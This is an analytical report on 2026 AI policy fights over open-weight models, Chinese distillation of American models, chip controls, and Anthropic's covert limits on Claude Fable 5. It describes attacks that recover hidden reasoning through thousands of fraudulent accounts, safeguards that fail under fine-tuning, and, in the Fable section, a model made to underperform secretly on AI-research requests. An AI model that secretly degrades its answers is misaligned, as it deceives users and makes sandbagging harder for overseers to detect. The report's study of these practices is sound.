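As an example of a danger that favours attackers, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly weaponise a virus able to cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the United States authorised its first vaccine exceptionally quickly, that December. Manufacturers and health workers then had to produce and deliver billions of doses.

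Wide access to a model would help defenders much less in biology than it does in software. Researchers could use it to design vaccines or detect outbreaks, but people would still have to run clinical trials and build factories, however many copies of the model they had. And while a software company can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, nobody can vaccinate the world against every virus an attacker might make.

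This doesn't establish how large the danger is. Growing and spreading a virus takes practical skill, which written advice may not supply, and Amodei gives no measurement of how much current models help. He says only that sufficiently capable models "may" create this problem. If they do, publishing one would be an irreversible mistake, so it makes sense to test whether a model can give this help before releasing it.

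The letter's signatories defend wide access with examples from computer security and don't discuss biology. Amodei's one developed objection is about biology, so each side's best argument goes largely unanswered. Someone could reasonably accept both arguments and support wide access to models that find software flaws, but not to models that make biological weapons much easier to build. That distinction is hard to apply because the same general-purpose model may do both.

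### Safeguards that survive release

The two sides would have less to argue about if developers could publish a model that stayed safe after other people altered it. Even Hedlin (2026), who defends American open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that the usual safeguards don't achieve this.

Some developers also build weaker safeguards than others. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as one of several Chinese models that lack guardrails. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, independent tests found that people could get such models to ignore their restrictions far more easily than American ones. This matters to a business that uses the model as supplied, since customers might trick its chatbot into misbehaving, but it matters less to a determined attacker, who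 could alter even a well-protected open model.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand further training, with mixed results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published methods that their developers had reported to be tamper-resistant, and found that fairly small changes to the test made the protection fail. Surviving several attacks therefore does not show that a safeguard will survive others.

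Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, far more than models protected by earlier methods. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a search engine. They were also much smaller than Kimi K3, so we don't know how well the method would work on the best open models.

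Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can do most office work without knowing how to modify viruses, so its developer loses little by leaving that knowledge out. Removing knowledge useful for hacking would also weaken an ability customers pay for, because finding flaws in software requires much the same understanding of code as repairing them. Filtering is the most promising safeguard for open models, and it addresses biological threats, where defenders are weakest.

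Amodei acknowledges this kind of progress. He writes that there may be promising ways to make open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, or building a model with separable parts. A mandatory test could reward such work, because a developer that had removed the dangerous knowledge could pass without controlling every user. The test would have to resemble OpenAI's misuse test of gpt-oss, preferably with outsiders deciding whether the model passed.

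### What each side stood to gain

Nearly all the prominent signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Open models give Nvidia customers beyond the few companies that train the largest closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that these customers could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips.

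Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, complained on 1 July that the AI companies' usage-based pricing had "gone completely wrong". Palantir also announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open models for government agencies. Replit, which helps people write software with AI, buys access to models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Fireworks and Together AI, which also signed, sell computing services that run open models. DoorDash, another signatory, sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). SpaceX also signed, and it owns Anysphere, which based its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi.

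The closed companies had a lot of business to protect. In August, open models received 60 per cent of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), and most of those models were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a report by two House committees, which also found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but its figures also exclude companies that run open models on their own machines.

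UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that the number of paid tokens on the marketplace grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by 83 per cent. The figures do not separate open models from closed ones, so they cannot show how much of the drop open models caused, but they do show that a company can lose a lot of pricing power in a growing market.

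OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain by revenue, since it sells closed models and had reportedly lobbied for tighter restrictions on Chinese models. But signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model or stop lobbying. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But the administration had also effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, so by this logic Anthropic had even more reason to sign.

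Amodei's proposals also suit his company. AI Central observes that chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money that companies like Anthropic spend on training. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but it already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so the extra cost would probably be smaller than for a company starting from nothing. Restrictions on chip sales to China would directly cost Nvidia business, and the letter Nvidia signed doesn't mention them.

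Amodei's rejection of a ban is weak evidence against the claim that he only wanted protection from competitors. A ban would have removed some of the cheapest competitors, but officials seemed unlikely to impose one, and he risked little by opposing it publicly. His refusal to sign the letter is slightly stronger evidence. Anthropic could have avoided much of the criticism by signing, as OpenAI did, and could still have lobbied for testing and chip controls. Instead, Amodei objected to specific claims in the letter and accepted the bad publicity. A company trying to protect its sales might also have refused, to keep its argument for regulation consistent, but signing would have been easier.

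The lobbying reports do not necessarily contradict Amodei. A company can press officials for tighter restrictions on Chinese models without asking them to ban open weights, and his own proposals include several such restrictions. His denial therefore addresses the accusation about a ban, but not the broader accusation that Anthropic sought rules that would hurt its competitors.

### What Washington had decided by December

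On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. The framework excluded American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the government wanted developers to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Submission was voluntary, and officials did not intend to publish the framework. Officials might review open models later if those models' abilities improved sharply. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models, without limiting it to American ones.

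The exemption is odd as a safety measure because it excuses open models from testing, even though developers cannot withdraw them after release as they can closed models. It makes more sense while open models trail, because closed models then reach each dangerous ability first, and testing them gives officials some warning of what open models will be able to do a few months later. That reasoning would fail if an open model took the lead, or if its developer released it without safeguards that the closed one had.

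Reuters called the exemption a win for supporters of open models, such as Nvidia. The exemption came eleven days after the letter, but the letter may not have caused it, because the administration's AI Action Plan had already encouraged open-weight models in July 2025. For the time being, companies selling closed models faced testing requests that their open competitors avoided, the opposite of what critics had accused them of seeking.

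The government did less to help American developers build open models. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee passed a bill that would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models and identify barriers to their use (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

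Chinese models received less favourable treatment. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), though private companies could still use them. In November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. AsiaOne reports that this would discourage companies from using the models but would not restrict them outright. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

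Two House committee chairmen wanted to go further. They had begun their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In November they urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. They also proposed a national programme that would give American open-model developers public computing power, government customers and lawful access to closed models for training. Uren found the committees vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models, but welcomed the programme. He expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbyists to hate the proposed access to closed models, since it would amount to legal distillation.

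On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy" was strong support for open-weight models. The day before, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang after his resignation. People familiar with the matter said Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had intervened partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open models. The White House did not comment on that connection.

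By early December, the federal government had not restricted open-weight models as a category. The policy could still change quickly, because the testing exemption depends on a voluntary framework. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. The Democrats were promising investigations of AI companies and Nvidia.

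## Chinese competitors: copying claims, chip controls and customer bans

The US government did not restrict open-weight models as a category, but American officials and AI companies tried to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, buying or renting advanced chips, and becoming the companies' customers. Anthropic supported all three restrictions, which would hurt its competitors.

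### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or questions from its customers, then saves the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the same answers word for word. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which saves the developer from paying people to do it.

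Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the basic method in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015). They trained a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible answer. A competitor using an API usually sees only the words the teacher outputs, so it has less to learn from. That makes the teacher's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, especially valuable. American developers now hide or summarise this reasoning, and many of the 2026 accusations concern attempts to recover it.

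Distillation saves computing power because the student model doesn't have to find good answers by itself. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer training it by trial and error must generate about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If a stronger model can already solve the problem, a single request to it may be enough, because its developer has already used the computing power for the failed attempts.

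In its R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights. A Qwen model trained by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, solved 73 per cent.

However, the student must already be a capable model, so its developer still has to pay for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, said that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models. A chip shortage would do more to delay new flagship models, which need large pretraining runs.

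### The accusations

OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were being used to get around its access restrictions. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*.

Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. It gave a longer list in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows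 Anthropic's counts, in which an exchange is one request and its answer.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
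| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at its peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts cannot be added together. Not every exchange became training data, either. Zhipu, for example, used some to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But most of the counts are large enough to matter, because they are far above the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

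Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the developers mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access using false identities and stolen payment cards. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax secretly ran its own proxy service. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, presenting its answers as their own models' work, and saving some of them for training. If so, people who chose a Chinese model were unknowingly sending their data to an American company.

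Anthropic used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies to identify the developers. It said the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The White House joined the accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that campaigns based mainly in China had used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In July he claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba,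 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had obtained billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also called distillation itself legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

OpenAI added a narrower accusation on 30 September. It said that more than 4,000 users had sent 16,000 requests using a technique for recovering hidden reasoning on two days in July. It attributed a core part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one organisation was behind all of it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

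### The replies and the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Anthropic's February accusation, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In July Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3 had improved because of original changes to its architecture, not distillation. That explanation leaves open whether Moonshot ran the accounts. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander".

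Outsiders can check little of this because the companies keep the account records private. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Independent researchers confirmed that the copying was technically possible, but their work does not show who did it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, and could no longer do so after the companies responded to their warning.

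Because the American agencies have no model to sell, their support makes the accusation more credible. But Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

The claim about Fable 5 is weaker than the rest. According to Anthropic's September report, the campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers targeted its Opus models, and the vast majority of the customer requests that it traced from Moonshot went to Opus. The report describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot would also have had little time, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and K3 appeared on 16 July. The government may have evidence that it hasn't published, and a developer can do some late training in a few weeks, but nothing public establishes the claim.

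Large-scale copying probably took place. Two competing companies gave specific, similar accounts of it, and nobody has offered a better explanation for the traffic. It is far less certain how much the copying improved Chinese models. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the July campaign by the 28th, and Anthropic strengthened its defences that summer, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still came close to the best closed models in November. Moonshot may have used data it had already collected, but it may also be good at building models.

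These defences also burden honest customers. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, can ask people to verify their identity, and limits how new API customers can edit a conversation with Fable 5.1. Researchers studying how a model reasons therefore see less than before.

### Did the accusers ask permission?

The American companies also trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The New York Times makes a similar complaint about OpenAI in its own lawsuit. A novelist whose books helped to train Claude might have little sympathy for Anthropic when someone else trains on Claude. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone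 distill it.

The companies' best answer is that they object to the fraud, since stealing a payment card is wrong whatever the thief buys with it. Customers also agree to terms of service, while most authors never agreed to anything. But if a Chinese developer paid for its own account and only broke the terms, the companies' complaint would look much more like the authors' complaint against Anthropic. It might even be weaker, because American copyright protects human authors, so text written by a model may not belong to anyone.

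This uncertainty may explain why the companies went to Congress. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that they chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Export controls didn't cover distillation either, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want protection, especially as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But it also gave investors a reason to pay less for those shares by saying that competitors could copy its main product cheaply.

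### Chips: Anthropic against Nvidia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions and enforce them better. He argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it cannot make enough good chips itself. Anthropic also wants to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.

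Distillation complicates this argument because Chinese models have kept improving despite the controls. In February Anthropic replied that much of the improvement came from American models, and that copying them on a large scale also takes advanced chips. This may be true, but it makes the policy hard to test, because poor Chinese models would be taken as evidence that the controls work and good ones as evidence of copying. A fairer test would be a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, which Chan calls "the real benchmark going forward". Its training data would also have to exclude answers copied from American models.

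Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they push Chinese developers towards Huawei, giving it more money and engineers to improve its chips. He wanted the world's AI, including China's, to depend on American technology. Nvidia also had a lot of revenue at stake. It had just taken a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and Huang said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

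In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. This weakens Huang's argument, because if China wants to replace Nvidia anyway, American chip sales will not keep it dependent for long. They would mainly give Chinese developers more computing power until Huawei catches up.

Anthropic has no Chinese sales to lose, and the controls slow its competitors. It also buys chips, and in 2025 it supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, one of Anthropic's suppliers, opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence law. Anthropic's willingness to argue against a supplier is some evidence of conviction, but Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which suggests that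 the argument had done Anthropic little harm.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case the following month.

The department then tightened the rules on renting computing power. Export controls had governed where a chip went but not who used it over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally train a model in a data centre in South-East Asia. Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced GB300 systems in Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA, the department said on 1 December that some operators already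 doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. It will decide requests case by case.

The rule affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Users of these open models, including American start-ups, would also have to wait.

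Amodei and Huang may each be right, over different periods. Chan expects the controls to widen the American lead in the near term but later make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo thinks 2027 will show whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs at close to Western performance.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms had long excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell its products, wherever the organisation operates. It said such companies might have to share data with their governments or help their armed forces. It also gave a commercial reason, saying they could use Claude to distill models and compete with American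 companies.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6 per cent. No outsider has checked either estimate. The net loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic was limiting customers' use of its coding tool that summer and could probably sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

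Even so, the customer ban is better evidence of sincerity than the lobbying over chips, because Anthropic refused paying customers whom its competitors were free to take. Zhipu quickly offered free tokens to Claude customers who switched to its model.

Checking who owns a company is a crude way to find dangerous customers. It excludes a Chinese-owned games studio in Europe that wants help with its code, but Anthropic's later figures suggest that it doesn't stop a laboratory willing to open thousands of accounts under false names. The ban probably hindered honest companies more than determined copiers, but it let Anthropic close a Chinese developer's account without first proving that the developer was distilling Claude.

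OpenAI restricted access by location. In June 2024 it told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. Eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies offered discounts to the customers OpenAI turned away.

### National security and safety

People often defend these restrictions on both safety and national security grounds, but the two arguments don't support the same measures. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus is dangerous in both China and the United States. The national security argument depends on who has the model and what they would do with it.

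Distillation raises a safety problem. A copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and Anthropic's research found that it can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking skills of American models, abandoning Fable because of its safeguards and switching to models it considered less protected. These risks would be just as worrying if an American company did the copying. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, defines "adversarial" distillation partly by whether it serves a foreign adversary (CNAS (2026) also describes distillation's ordinary uses). That makes sense for national security, but a safety rule would have to cover American copiers too.

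The chip controls are mainly a national security measure, meant to address Amodei's fear that authoritarian countries will take the lead in AI. He thinks they also help safety indirectly, by slowing developers that American law can't reach. A larger American lead could also give American developers more time for testing, if they used it for that.

The safety argument is weakest for the customer ban. A Chinese-owned company that uses Claude openly faces the same safeguards and monitoring as any other customer. If Anthropic turns it away, it may choose a Chinese open model with weaker safeguards and monitoring. The case for the ban therefore depends on what these customers might do for the Chinese state. Anthropic has some evidence for that concern. It says Moonshot forwarded users' requests, and it found one from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse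 surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek's requests included work on a police system for comparing people's movements with police records.

### Sanctions and China's response

By autumn 2026 Washington had threatened Chinese AI companies more than it had punished them. On 5 June the White House ordered agencies to work with private companies against malicious distillation. In July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List is a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on it, and officials usually refuse. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not yet listed any company over distillation.

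A US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). China controls most of the rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. The White House's April memo also came just before Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

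Zhipu's case gives some idea of what blacklisting would achieve. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company in January 2025, well before the distillation dispute, but Zhipu kept publishing models and began working with Huawei. This may be why Triolo doesn't count it among the companies most dependent on overseas Nvidia chips.

Congress has mostly treated Chinese AI as a risk to the people who use it. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI. The defence law Congress passed that December was much narrower, barring DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems. Neither measure would stop a Chinese developer from distilling an American model.

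China's commerce ministry responded to the July threats by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. The ministry said the US accusations had no factual or legal basis, and promised "all necessary measures" if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

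## Limits on using Claude to build AI, and suppliers that cut off rivals

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies restricted who could use its models. American AI companies also restrict what any customer may do with their models, and they have cut off American competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that its newest model would give weaker answers to people building advanced AI, without notifying them when it did so. It apologised within two days.

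### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but Anthropic's ban is the broadest. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* bar businesses from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model, and from helping anyone else to do so. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking this rule.

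In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing AI models, with two exceptions. Customers could build models that sort or classify data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell them, and they could customise OpenAI's own models through its paid service. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. In July 2026, OpenAI still banned consumers from using outputs to develop competing models.

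Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers from using the service to build models that compete with it. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* still listed this ban in May 2026. Google's general terms also restrict using its AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, but ConductAtlas points out that these terms don't precisely define which content they cover.

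The difference matters to a start-up that wants a model's help writing a coding assistant that runs on Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic's terms would probably forbid using Claude for this, because the assistant would compete with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. The OpenAI and Google clauses cover only competing models, which the start-up isn't building.

All these bans are hard to enforce. A request to speed up training code looks much the same whether it comes from a competitor or a student, and a contract will do little to deter a company that opens accounts under false names. Anthropic used this argument to justify building limits into the model itself.

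### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers, but with extra filters. If a filter detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI differently. In the original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, it said that Fable would still answer these requests but that Anthropic would make it less effective, and that users would not see this happening. The card named three possible methods:

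- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- Steering vectors alter the numbers that the model computes while it works, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change the model's behaviour, which is much cheaper than retraining the whole model.

The limits applied to what Anthropic called "frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model). Anthropic's examples were building pretraining systems and the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

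thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The 0.03 per cent is an average over everyone who uses Fable. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as others did, Anthropic would have weakened about 30 per cent of their requests. AI laboratories probably use Fable much more than average, so the true share may have been lower, but it could easily have been large enough to disrupt their work.

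Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of the model's system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Some news reports described the policy wrongly, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which said Anthropic had left the restriction out of the model's documentation. Few customers were likely to read the disclosure, because the card was 319 pages long and the launch announcement described only the visible filters. Those who did read it learned that Anthropic would weaken some answers, but could not tell which ones.

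### Why Anthropic said it did this

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for limiting this work. The company feared that Claude would help other developers build models as dangerous as Anthropic's own, possibly without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical limits would affect those most willing to ignore the terms.

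After the complaints began, Anthropic added a national security reason. A spokesperson said the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

As with the restrictions on Chinese companies, safety and national security justify different measures. Anthropic's limits depend on the subject of a request, so they also affect American developers who are as careful as Anthropic. The limits are therefore broader than either safety or national security requires, although Anthropic would find it hard to judge every customer's safeguards.

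Anthropic's own tests also suggested that the danger was fairly modest. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and it saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi noticed that these findings are in tension with limits meant to stop the model from accelerating competitors. They are still compatible, because a model can save a competitor weeks of work without doubling anyone's rate of progress. But if the speed-up is small, the limits have only a small safety benefit.

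A heading in the card also calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase suggests that Anthropic considered competition as well as safety when it designed them, even if the company meant only that they enforced the contract's ban on competing uses.

### The complaint about secrecy

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and had led work on open models at the research institute AI2, objected to the secrecy. He wrote that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without his being told. He accepted that Anthropic could openly filter questions about hacking and biology, and asked why it had not done the same for AI research. He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his field.

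The secrecy could have spoiled research even if Anthropic's filter worked as intended. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to write the code for a new training method, and the method performs badly. She would normally look for a bug or conclude that the idea was poor. With hidden limits, she would also have to consider whether Anthropic had weakened the code, with no reliable way to find out. A university group that measured Fable's skill at AI research might also publish a score that was too low. Engadget reports that researchers, who had paid for these answers, worried that they had wasted their money.

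Hidden limits create a problem for safety researchers, who try to detect models that underperform on purpose. The system card discusses the risk that a Claude model could undermine research at other AI companies without being told to. If an outside researcher found Fable writing subtly bad training code, she could not easily tell whether the model had developed a dangerous tendency or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it.

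Most users would never have triggered the limits, but they had no way of knowing that. thezvi argued that the resulting suspicion could do more harm than the limits, because people would blame hidden sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. He would have preferred a visible filter, even if it affected ten times as many requests.

Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade help with machine-learning research without telling the user. He thought the policy would damage the reputation of AI safety by strengthening the argument that safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

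### The complaint about withholding help

Other critics said the restriction would have been a problem even if Anthropic had been open about it. Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2 in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model to develop more advanced AI. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing.

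It would do so only until another laboratory took the lead, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Companies would also have a reason to hide how good their models were. But Howard was right that Anthropic exempted itself, the developer it trusted most. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger, and no outsider had judged its safeguards good enough to justify the exemption.

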